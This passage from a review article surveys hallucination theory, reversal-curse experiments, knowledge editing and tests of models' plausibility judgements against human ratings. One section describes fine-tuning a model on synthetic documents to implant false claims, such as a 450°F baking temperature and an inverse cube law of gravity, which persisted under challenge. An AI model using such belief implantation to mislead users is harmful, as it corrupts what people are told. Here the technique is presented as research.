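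Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had people and four language models judge whether each new output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed this test was close to the share that were new. The judges did not assess whether the outputs were true, so the experiment is only weak evidence about factual errors.

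### Facts that follow a pattern

The assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from falsehoods is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for much of what people know. Someone who has never read that plumbers buy sandwiches can still work out that this is more likely than sandwiches buying plumbers. A model can do the same if it has learned that people buy things and that food does not. The bounds imply very little about this kind of everyday knowledge, which was tested with the sentences about teachers and laptops.

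In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that the assumption, taken literally, leaves almost no probability for new true statements, so no model could make a scientific discovery. They instead divide unseen statements into two groups. A small group, which they call the frontier, contains candidates with a reasonable chance of being true given the data, and the rest are almost all false.

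The frontier makes discoveries possible but does not eliminate errors. If each candidate has a 20 to 50 percent chance of being true, a model that produces candidates should make one discovery for every one to four hallucinations. Facts that appear once are useful in this version of the theory. A high share of them indicates that much remains unseen, so a calibrated model gives more probability to unseen statements, some of which are discoveries.

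Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on datasets in which they controlled the share of facts that appeared once. The two tasks were to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and to propose changes to DNA sequences. An output counted as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer published after the model's knowledge cutoff. In both tasks, and for two families of models, a higher share of facts that appeared once led to more discoveries. The effect was weaker when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts.

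### Validity and breadth

A model that always says "I don't know" avoids errors but gives up nearly everything useful it could say. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies this trade-off between validity and breadth in a different mathematical setting. The true set of statements is one of a known collection of candidate sets, and the model has to learn from examples what it can produce. Validity, which the paper calls "consistency", means producing only statements in the true set, and breadth means being able to produce all of them.

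Earlier in 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had proved that validity alone is achievable. Their algorithm works for any countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. After some finite time, it makes no more errors but keeps producing new members of the true set.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, illustrate this with sets of whole numbers. One candidate is the set of all whole numbers, including negative ones. Every other candidate consists of a particular number and all those above it, such as the numbers from 7 up. After the examples 7, 12 and 9, a model can safely produce 13, because every candidate that fits the examples also contains 13. It can continue forever without error.

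But the model can't determine whether 6 is in the true set. Suppose a model eventually achieves both validity and breadth for every candidate, and an opponent chooses the examples. The opponent shows 7, 8, 9 and so on until the model's range is exactly the numbers from 7 up. This must happen, because those numbers might be the true set. The opponent then shows 6 and more of the higher numbers until the range is exactly the numbers from 6 up, then shows 5, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent shows every whole number, so the true set is all of them. But the model's range is too narrow infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it eventually achieves breadth, so no such model can exist.

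Kalavasis and colleagues proved that models that produce text one token at a time cannot have both validity and breadth when no algorithm can identify the true set from the examples, as is the case for most collections of interest. The result holds whether the examples are random or chosen by an opponent. In a later paper, they extended it to every kind of generator. They also considered a weaker form of breadth, in which the model may miss a finite number of valid strings. This weaker form is achievable for more collections, but not for the regular languages, a class of patterns much simpler than any human language.

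Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a model can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable collection if it is also given examples of invalid strings. In the number game, a model that learned that 6 was invalid and 7 was valid would know the true set at once. The researchers suggest that feedback after pre-training may similarly reduce errors because it can show a model what not to say.

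The trade-off also depends on how breadth is measured. Kleinberg and Fan Wei ranked the valid strings in a fixed order and measured what fraction of them a model eventually produces. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that, for any countable collection, an algorithm can produce half of the true set while making only a finite number of errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because an opponent may show the other half as examples before the algorithm produces them. The paper also proves that some collections require infinitely many errors, but these are all uncountable. Any collection in which each set has its own finite description is countable, so this result probably matters little in practice.

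Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, added deadlines. They ranked strings from most to least preferred and counted a string towards breadth only if the model produced it in time. These deadlines are unrelated to facts going out of date. For some collections, any model that eventually stops making errors achieves no breadth under this rule, however long the deadlines are.

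A model can do much better if it keeps making errors but at an ever lower rate. Suppose the string in position *i* is due by step $i^2$, so that the hundredth string is due by step 10,000. Ganju and colleagues proved that a model can then produce half of the true set on time while its error rate approaches zero, but only if the rate falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, where *t* is the number of steps. If the deadlines grow only in proportion to *i*, this is impossible.

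These results all describe what happens over an unlimited number of examples. They show that a model may have to make some errors to cover more of the truth, but they don't predict how many errors any real model will make.

### Can errors become negligible?

The strongest claims that hallucination is inevitable rest on a proof that Xu and colleagues published in 2024. Every language model is a computer program, so all possible models can be put in a numbered list. For each model, one can pick an unused question and define its right answer as something other than the model's answer. Returning to each model infinitely many times produces a single set of right answers for which every possible model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

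Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this proof but argue that it does not explain failures in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that people very rarely ask. Suppose people ask one question half the time, another a quarter of the time, another an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answered only the 20 most common questions correctly would be wrong on all the others, but only about one in a million questions asked would be among them.

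Suzuki and colleagues prove that, given enough error-free training data, the probability of an error can be as small as one likes, whatever the right answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers and returns nothing when it doesn't recognise a question. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues argue that when real models fail, the cause must therefore be the data or the algorithm rather than a law of computation, but they do not propose the program as a practical method.

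This answers Xu and colleagues well, but it does not refute Kalai and Vempala, whose result Suzuki and colleagues explicitly set aside. Suzuki and colleagues say that result applies when the training data and the real world have different distributions, but Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same distribution that defines the facts. The two results are still compatible. The memorising program succeeds only if its data already contain nearly every question people will ask. The missing mass is then close to zero, and so is Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate. No corpus comes close to meeting that condition for obscure birthdays and lunches.

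### What counts as an error

Kalai and Vempala define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. Das and Srivastava, who use the same definition, point out that it ignores meaning. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, and any popular myth in the source counts as a fact. The theorems are therefore about agreement with a source, which is the same as factual accuracy only if the source contains all the relevant truths and no falsehoods. They do not compare a model's output with what people believe.

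None of these theorems concerns self-consistency either, since they classify each output separately as valid or invalid. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real facts overlap. If a woman had lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, she has eaten there at least once, but their proof treats the two statements as unrelated. The theorems also don't account for contradictions between outputs. Suppose one model always gives 3 July as the birthday of anyone it doesn't know, while another gives a new random date each time someone asks. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, both will be wrong on average 364 times in 365, although only the first is self-consistent.

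## Training experiments: why learning a fact does not bring its consequences

The proofs treat each statement as separate, but people can infer many statements from others. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. To find out whether language models make such inferences, researchers invent facts that no model can have learned, train a model on them and ask it about their consequences.

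### From A to B but not back

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) made up celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description. For another 30, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, meaning they continued training a finished base model on a small amount of new text. They tested it with wordings that were not in the training text.

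When the question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time and the right description 50.0 percent of the time. Descriptions scored lower partly because they are harder to reproduce exactly. When the question reversed the order, the model never gave the right name and gave the right description 0.1 percent of the time. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have been right 3.3 percent of the time.

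A model that answers wrongly might still have learned to give the correct name a higher probability than other names, so Berglund and colleagues also compared log probabilities. In one run of the largest model, the correct name had an average log probability of −10.47 after its description, and a random wrong name had −10.28. They found no statistically significant difference at any model size. Using more data, changing the training settings and adding celebrities described in both orders did not help either.

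The loss explains why. In the sentence about Daphne Barrington, her name comes first, so the loss contains terms for predicting "director" and the film's title from text that begins with her name, but no term for predicting her name from the film. Each update therefore makes the description more probable after the name, but need not make the name more probable after the description. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe a 2024 proof of this by Hanlin Zhu's team for a simplified one-layer network. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the one from B to A, so the probability of B after A approaches 1 while the probability of A after B never rises above chance.

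The training objective does not favour this outcome. Writers who state a fact in one order often state it in the other too, so a model that reversed facts by itself would predict text better. Berglund and colleagues included the celebrities described in both orders to encourage the models to reverse facts, but the models did not learn to do so.

This failure affects only facts that models learn in training. If the prompt contains "A is B", they can easily infer that B is A. People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people cannot recall one direction at all.

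### Facts that a question cannot bring out

A model can fail to answer a question even when the question follows the order of the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 fictional people, giving each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies and fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. Then they asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

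With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the text did not solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Accuracy was 41 percent when the five biographies differed only in wording, and 70 percent when they differed only in the order of the same six sentences.

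Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the cause with probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. As the model read a biography, they checked at which word a probe could first identify each attribute. With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. The model had apparently learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. It had not learned to connect the employer with the person's name, which is the only detail about the person that a question includes. Birth dates, which always came straight after the name, were a partial exception, and the model answered 33 percent of questions about them correctly. When the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the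 probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly near the start of a biography.

So a model can encode a fact well enough to complete the original sentence and still be unable to recall it when someone asks. This helps explain why models do badly on facts that few documents mention, since those facts appear in fewer wordings as well as less often.

Adding questions to the pre-training text also helped. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. It correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even when the training text had only one biography per person. But questions made up 80 percent of the entries in that training mix, far more than in any ordinary corpus.

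### Word order or the meaning of "son"?

A model that has learned "A is the father of B" might fail on a reverse question because it has not learned how "father" and "son" are related. Or it might have learned this but be unable to get from B back to A. To separate these explanations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, 2026) trained models from scratch on text about small groups of invented people. For most groups, the text stated each relation both ways, so the models could learn that a father's male child is his son. For 500 test groups, it stated each relation only one way, such as "A is the father of B".

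If the training text says "A is the father of B," the question "Who is the son of A?" keeps A before B but uses a relation that the text never stated. "Who is the father of B?" uses the stated relation in the opposite order. With 2,000 training groups and the best number of passes, the models correctly answered more than 95 percent of the questions about unstated relations. Their best score on stated relations in the opposite order was about 50 percent. The gap was similar for friendship, where the inverse relation has the same name and the model has no second word to learn. Zhu and colleagues therefore attribute reversal failure mainly to word order.

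Good answers about sons do not prove that these models had learned a general rule. Models trained on 2,000 groups almost always failed to complete "B is the son of" when the prompt stated "A is the father of B" with names that were not in the training text. They may have relied on associations between particular names. Models trained on 10,000 groups correctly completed 95 percent of such prompts if the training text described each group in ten ways, but only 13.5 percent if it described each group in one way. The gap between the two orders persisted in models that had learned the rule, which supports the explanation based on word order.

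The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"). In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide both orders automatically by training on every text twice, once normally and once backwards with names kept intact. A backward sentence would read "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington". This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

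### The wife of Alice's husband

A model can learn some reverse facts without any training sentence in the reverse order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) paired 100 wives and husbands at random and fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights. They used four questions for each couple.

| Question | Answer | Purpose |
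|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | Training, repeated six times |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | Training |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | Training |
| The wife of Bob is? | Alice | Test |

Bob never comes before Alice in the training text, and only the top line says who is married to whom. When the researchers trained the model on the marriages alone, it answered almost none of the test questions. When they added the other lines, it answered about half of them.

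The extra lines teach the model that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name. The model has also learned that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so it can infer that Bob's wife is Alice. Similarly, a model that has learned that two people live in Japan and that one speaks Japanese may infer that the other does too.

Ma and colleagues also prove that adding such "identity bridges" works in an idealised network with one layer. The idea is easiest to see with a single couple and a matrix of weights that records how strongly each name in a question supports each name as the answer:

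$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for Alice and Bob in the question, and the rows stand for Alice and Bob in the answer. The marriage sets the weight at the bottom left, and the statements that link each person to themselves set the two on the diagonal. No statement sets *x*, the weight from Bob to Alice. In this network, training tends towards the simplest matrix that fits the data, meaning the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For *x* between 0 and 1 the norm is $\sqrt{(x-1)^2+4}$, which is smallest when *x* is 1, so the simplest solution includes the link from Bob to Alice. If the training text contains only the marriage, the diagonal weights can be zero, and in the simplest solution both they and *x* are zero.

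In the real model, success depended heavily on the details. The more natural statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the "names" were one-token numbers, but about 10 percent for three-token names, and many full names are longer than that. The score ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on one training setting. The model also tended to repeat the name from the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. A web corpus is also unlikely to contain these bridging statements, since hardly anyone has a reason to write that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice.

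### One fact or two entries?

Other remedies change the training objective. A model can learn to restore hidden words from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model pre-trained to fill gaps, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) investigated what this kind of training changes inside a model. On reverse questions about the invented celebrities, BERT, which learns by filling gaps, scored 86.4 percent. Gemma 3, which normally predicts the next token, scored close to zero with ordinary next-token training. It scored 45.0 percent when fine-tuned on sentences that were each preceded by a copy with words hidden.

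The researchers then repeated the training, still hiding other words but never A, the name that the reverse question asks for. Accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets where they tried this. The models therefore had to practise predicting A itself, not just use the text on both sides of a hidden word.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity just before they completed a fact in each direction. If a model stored a single fact that it could use both ways, the two patterns should have been alike, or at least related in a regular way, but they were far apart. Given the change in activity between two facts, a probe also had trouble telling whether the second was the reverse of the first or a different fact. The confusion extended to unrelated facts in Gemma but was mainly with facts about the same person in BERT. The researchers conclude that both models probably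 store the two directions separately. Their tests would miss a nonlinear link, and the comparison of distances used only 20 facts.

The theory of Jeon and colleagues is compatible with this. They studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order. In their one-layer version, hiding A in "A is B" during training strengthens a weight from B to A, which the model can use wherever the two words appear. This explains how training on one word order can help with the other. But this weight is separate from the one from A to B, and it grows because training includes predicting A.

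Training models to fill gaps in text has its own problem. Allen-Zhu and Li found that BERT-style models, which are trained this way, could answer questions about the fictional biographies only when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date. Varying the text did not help. If a model stores a fact as two entries, its answers agree only while both entries are right, and an update to one may not change the other.

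### Changing a fact after training

Knowledge editing updates a model by altering selected weights instead of retraining it from scratch. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested what else changes when an edit succeeds. If an edit changes Lionel Messi's team from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, the model should also change his country of residence. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should include that brother when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Prince's sister and mother correctly.

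Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had the necessary facts beforehand. Three editing methods still averaged only 38 to 66 percent accuracy across the models. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson for Prince, but much less often to logical consequences. For one method applied to GPT-J, an open model, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 percent for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about popular subjects, which have more related facts that need to change. The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact.

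Those models are now old, but *ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes a newer editing method, still describes logical consequences as the most challenging category.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had far more success by imitating pre-training. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write many news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. In one set of documents, cakes were usually baked at 450°F, rather than the real 350°F. The researchers asked the resulting model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. On such tasks, the model's answers usually fitted the implanted claim.

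The model also kept most of the implanted facts when the researchers told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate. In a separate test, letting Qwen3-32B think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference. A false fact placed in the prompt also affected related answers, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. A recent method of editing weights did poorly on nearly every test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training can make models hold on to facts in a prompt more firmly, though still less firmly than facts implanted through documents.

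These results partly contradict the idea that learning a fact does not bring its consequences. The models used the implanted facts in tasks that looked nothing like the documents, sometimes several logical steps away. But each collection of documents started from a description of several paragraphs that included supporting evidence and likely implications, so the training text may have spelled out some of the consequences. Variety mattered too, as it did with the biographies. Models fine-tuned on paraphrases of the description applied the fact less widely than models fine-tuned on different kinds of document. None of the main tests measured reversal.

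The method also worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a passage that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Training on more plausible claims made the model's answers more consistent with one another but less accurate.

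### From invented people to the web

Synthetic text is useful because researchers know exactly what it contains. A commercial model that gives Abraham Lincoln's correct birthplace may have extracted it from a biography, or its training text may have included the same question with its answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also notes that no fact in an invented biography follows from the others, so a correct answer shows recall rather than reasoning. The paper cites evidence that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

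On the web, a well-known fact appears in many wordings and in both orders, so experiments in which every sentence has the same order underestimate what a model will learn about famous people. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this variety may hide the reversal failure for common facts and leave it visible for rare ones. That would explain why GPT-4 could name a parent for most celebrities but often could not name the celebrity when given the parent's name. Berglund and colleagues could not check GPT-4's training text to confirm this. Golovneva and colleagues likewise argue that training on trillions of tokens does not remove the problem, because a few facts get most of the mentions.

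Common facts may help a model use rare ones, however. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of their fictional people several varied biographies, the model also became much better at answering questions about the people who had only one. The abundant text about real celebrities may teach a model to connect facts with names, which would help it answer questions about obscure people. If so, a small experiment in which everyone has only one biography would exaggerate the difficulty of answering such questions.

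A model that has already learned from ordinary text may also need a different amount of evidence than a new one. Zhu and colleagues trained a pre-trained version of GPT-2 on their invented groups. It correctly completed fewer than 40 percent of the prompts with new names after training on 30,000 groups, and about 99 percent after 50,000. They did not test whether it also had trouble with reversed word order, so their main result applies only to models trained from scratch on sentences built from templates.

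Kim, Lee and colleagues came closer to real pre-training in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024). They took copies of OLMo, an open model, from different stages of its pre-training and continued training them on biomedical abstracts. They inserted 130 paragraphs about invented people, places and things among the abstracts, ten times each. Copies from later stages learned less from the paragraphs and forgot more of what they had learned before. Kim and colleagues connect this with later copies using a narrower part of the network, which makes new facts more likely to overwrite old ones. When they increased the activity of little-used parts, the model learned more and forgot less. How well a model learns a fact may therefore depend on when the fact appears in training. Experiments that shuffle a small corpus and repeat it hundreds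 of times cannot measure this effect.

Like the proofs, most of these experiments concern arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from the sentences that state them. But a model can draw on countless sentences about teachers, shopping and computers, in every order, to learn that teachers buy laptops. A model's failure to reverse facts about invented names is therefore weak evidence that it would also misjudge which of two ordinary events is more likely.

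## Comparisons with human judgements

To test whether models judge ordinary events as people do, researchers give both the same sentences. People rate how plausible each sentence is, and the researchers compare these ratings with a model's log probabilities or with its answers to the same question. Many of these studies use base models and so measure what pre-training alone provides.

### Swapping the teacher and the laptop

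Because length and word frequency also affect log probabilities, a long sentence about an ordinary event can score lower than a short one about an absurd event. To reduce these effects, researchers use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in only one respect. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so length cannot explain a difference in their log probabilities, and word frequency matters much less. A model gets a pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher log probability, so guessing would be right half the time.

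Before their 2024 paper, Kauf and several of the same co-authors used this method in *Event knowledge in large language models* to test five models released between 2018 and 2023, the largest with 30 billion weights. They also used ratings from 658 people, about 23 for each sentence, on a scale from 1 to 7. People got a pair right if their average rating was higher for the plausible sentence.

In 128 of the pairs, swapping the nouns usually produced an impossible event, as with the laptop. The models got 93 to 98 percent of these right, and people got all of them right. In another 129 pairs, the swapped sentence was unlikely but possible, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models got 74 to 84 percent of these right, compared with 95 percent for people. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest scored lower than people.

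One reason for the difference is that simple word statistics help much more with the laptop pairs than with the nanny pairs. The word "laptop" is rarely the subject of "bought", while boys and nannies can both do many things. An older program that used statistics about which nouns accompany which verbs got 90 percent of the laptop pairs right but did no better than chance on the nanny pairs.

The human score on the laptop pairs is perfect partly because the researchers excluded anyone who did not rate the plausible sentences in that set at least one point higher than the implausible ones. The human figures also average about 23 ratings, which hides individual mistakes, so they don't show how accurate a typical person is. People, too, found the nanny pairs less clear-cut. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the plausible sentence higher by an average of 0.78 for the laptop pairs but only 0.38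 for the nanny pairs. Some of the models' errors were on pairs that people also found ambiguous.

The models' log probabilities matched human ratings much less closely when the researchers compared all the sentences at once. The average correlation was 0.59 for the laptop sentences and 0.17 for the nanny sentences. Sentences differ in wording and length, which affect log probabilities even when plausibility is the same.

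The models' scores carried over well to passive sentences such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher", but less well to synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, reports a similar weakness in systems built on language models, including RoBERTa from 2019. Their judgements of an event were inconsistent when its concepts were replaced with more general or more specific ones.

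### Asking the model instead

People in these experiments answer a question about plausibility, whereas a log probability measures how expected a piece of text is, so it might be fairer to ask the model the same question. In 2024, Kauf and colleagues compared direct questions with log probabilities on about 2,000 sentences. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with 7 billion weights.

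Log probabilities gave similar results in every family. On the nanny pairs, the six models scored 71 to 82 percent, while people scored 95. On the laptop pairs, the models scored 93 to 97 percent. On a third set, with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the models scored 91 to 93 percent and people scored 99.

Prompts gave much less stable results. The table shows how often Mistral got the nanny pairs right with each method.

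| Method | Base model (%) | Instruction-tuned model (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, without a prompt | 82 | 73 | 50 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 63 | 84 | 50 |
| Yes or no, with a definition of "plausible" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46 | 61 | 50 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 14 | 46 | 25 |

Chance is lower in the last row because the model had to answer "yes" to the plausible sentence and "no" to the implausible one. A model that always answered "yes" would score zero, so the 14 percent may largely reflect a tendency to give the same answer to both sentences. The range from 14 to 84 percent combines two versions of Mistral, but the instruction-tuned version alone ranged from 46 to 84 percent on the same events, with prompts that asked for much the same judgement.

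Falcon and MPT performed at chance level on every prompt, although their log probabilities ranked most of the pairs correctly. A model may fail a prompt because it does not follow the instructions or produce the right kind of answer, so a low prompting score is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Prompting can also give better results than log probabilities, since the instruction-tuned Mistral did better with its best prompt than either version of Mistral did on log probabilities.

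Instruction tuning did not generally improve results measured with log probabilities. In nine comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, the tuned version was significantly worse in two and significantly better in one. The largest drop was Mistral's on the nanny pairs, from 82 to 73 percent. Across the three model families, most of the difference on these pairs came from sentences in the active voice. The lack of a general improvement is a little surprising, since one might expect training on helpful answers to counteract the reporting bias in ordinary text.

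The prompts did not fully reproduce the human task. Each person rated many sentences in a session and could compare each one with those before it, but the models received every sentence separately. Kauf and colleagues also did not try to find the best prompt for each model.

### When an impossible word fits the topic

In the pairs about laptops and nannies, the better sentence always described a fairly typical event, so a model could do well by recognising typical events even if it could not tell unlikely events from impossible ones. Some earlier evidence on this comes from a 2022 study that used stories such as one about a woman who forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. People rate leaves as more sensible than water, though both are unusual. BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently give the possible but unusual word a higher probability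 than the impossible one, but GPT-3 did on average.

The writers of those stories had made sure that the possible and impossible words were equally related to the topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, instead varied this deliberately. They completed sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…" with five different words:

- "doctor" is typical and fits the topic;
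- "patient" is possible and fits the topic, but is unusual;
- "guest" is possible, but is unusual and unrelated to the topic;
- "medication" is impossible but fits the topic;
- "stamp" is impossible and unrelated to the topic.

The impossible words all name things that are not alive in a role that needs a living being. Everything before the last word is the same, so it cancels out when one compares two sentences. If *c* is the shared beginning, and ignoring the full stop,

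$$\log P(c,\text{guest})-\log P(c,\text{medication})=\log P(\text{guest}\mid c)-\log P(\text{medication}\mid c)$$

The test therefore measures which of the two words the model assigns the higher probability of coming next. Michaelov and colleagues used 154 English pairs for each comparison. They report 35 base models but list scores for 40, the largest of which has 14 billion weights. The table shows the lowest and highest of these scores.

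| Possible word | Impossible word | Lowest score (%) | Highest score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96 | 100 |
| doctor | medication | 86 | 98 |
| patient | stamp | 87 | 99 |
| patient | medication | 69 | 79 |
| guest | stamp | 68 | 85 |
| guest | medication | 17 | 43 |

In the last row, every model gave the impossible word the higher probability in most pairs. Another such pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "brake". The results were similar in Mandarin, where 25 models scored between 22 and 50 percent on 57 pairs.

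Larger models were no better at these hardest pairs. Michaelov and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, at 20 points during training. At the end of training, the smallest model scored 61 percent on pairs such as "doctor" and "medication", and the largest scored 92 percent. On pairs such as "guest" and "medication", they scored 30 and 29 percent. Newer models could do worse on these pairs. Google's first Gemma model with 7 billion weights scored 41 percent, and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion scored 17 percent. With more training, models seem to learn better which words belong to a topic, and on these pairs that knowledge leads them to the wrong answer.

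A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are, so a wrong ranking need not mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Michaelov and colleagues examined the effect of word frequency in a statistical analysis of the English pairs. The models were more often right when the possible word was common and the impossible one rare, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger than for any other factor. But typicality and relatedness to the topic also affected the scores when frequency was held constant, so frequency can explain some of the errors but not the whole pattern.

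A deeper version of the objection is that the training objective rewards a model for predicting what people write. People don't write about explorers or brakes giving parking tickets, but they often mention brakes and cars together. So "brake" might be the better prediction, even for a model that could correctly answer that brakes cannot write tickets. The result is therefore good evidence that a base model's probabilities are an unreliable guide to what is possible, but much weaker evidence about what the model knows. Lepori and colleagues have since replied that models' internal activity separates the impossible from the unlikely better than these scores suggest.

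In a 2012 experiment, people read about someone going to an art museum and waiting in a long line. The researchers replaced "line" with "painting" or "toothbrush", both of which make the sentence impossible. People's responses as they read indicated that they expected "painting" more strongly than "toothbrush". So people's immediate expectations also depend on the topic, although they can reject the sentence when they stop to think. A model's probability for the next word may have more in common with these immediate expectations than with a considered rating of plausibility.

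### One sentence in two contexts

Researchers can remove the effect of a sentence's own words and length by comparing the same sentence in two contexts. Kauf and colleagues did this with 100 short stories from a neuroscience experiment. One target sentence was "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail." It makes sense after a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary for Halloween, but not after "Anna was definitely a very cute child."

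In 90 to 99 percent of the stories, depending on the model, the unusual word ("beak" in this case) had a higher probability after the context that explained it. The pattern of these probabilities also resembled people's judgements of whether the sentences made sense. But the target sentence as a whole had a higher probability after that context in only 76 to 84 percent of the stories. Kauf and colleagues explain that the models quickly adjust to a surprising word. Once the girl has a beak, a yellow tail is much less surprising, whether or not she is wearing a costume. The log probability of the whole sentence therefore understates the models' sensitivity to the context.

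Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, used the same principle for a much larger test. Each of its 4,374 items has two contexts and two target sentences. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the contexts and $T_1$ and $T_2$ the targets, a model gets half a point for each of these that holds:

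$$P(T_1\mid C_1)>P(T_1\mid C_2)\qquad P(T_2\mid C_2)>P(T_2\mid C_1)$$

The same target appears on both sides of each inequality, so a model can't score higher just because one target is more common in text than the other.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 openly available models, with up to 70 billion weights, on items covering 11 domains of everyday knowledge. They also recruited 1,262 people to rate how much sense each combination of context and target made. People scored 95 percent overall, while the best model, an instruction-tuned Falcon with 40 billion weights, scored 80 percent.

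Models did best on social interactions, such as whether someone who is being rude to another person is respecting or insulting them. They averaged 86 percent, with a best score of 95, while people scored 100. They did worst on spatial relations, such as where Ali is relative to the piano, averaging 62 percent with a best score of 75, compared with 96 for people. One possible reason is reporting bias, since writers seldom need to say where everything is. One model, phi-1.5, did better than people on physical dynamics, which includes whether an object is rolling or sliding, scoring 92 percent compared with 83 for people. Phi-1.5 is a small model whose training relied heavily on text generated by other models.

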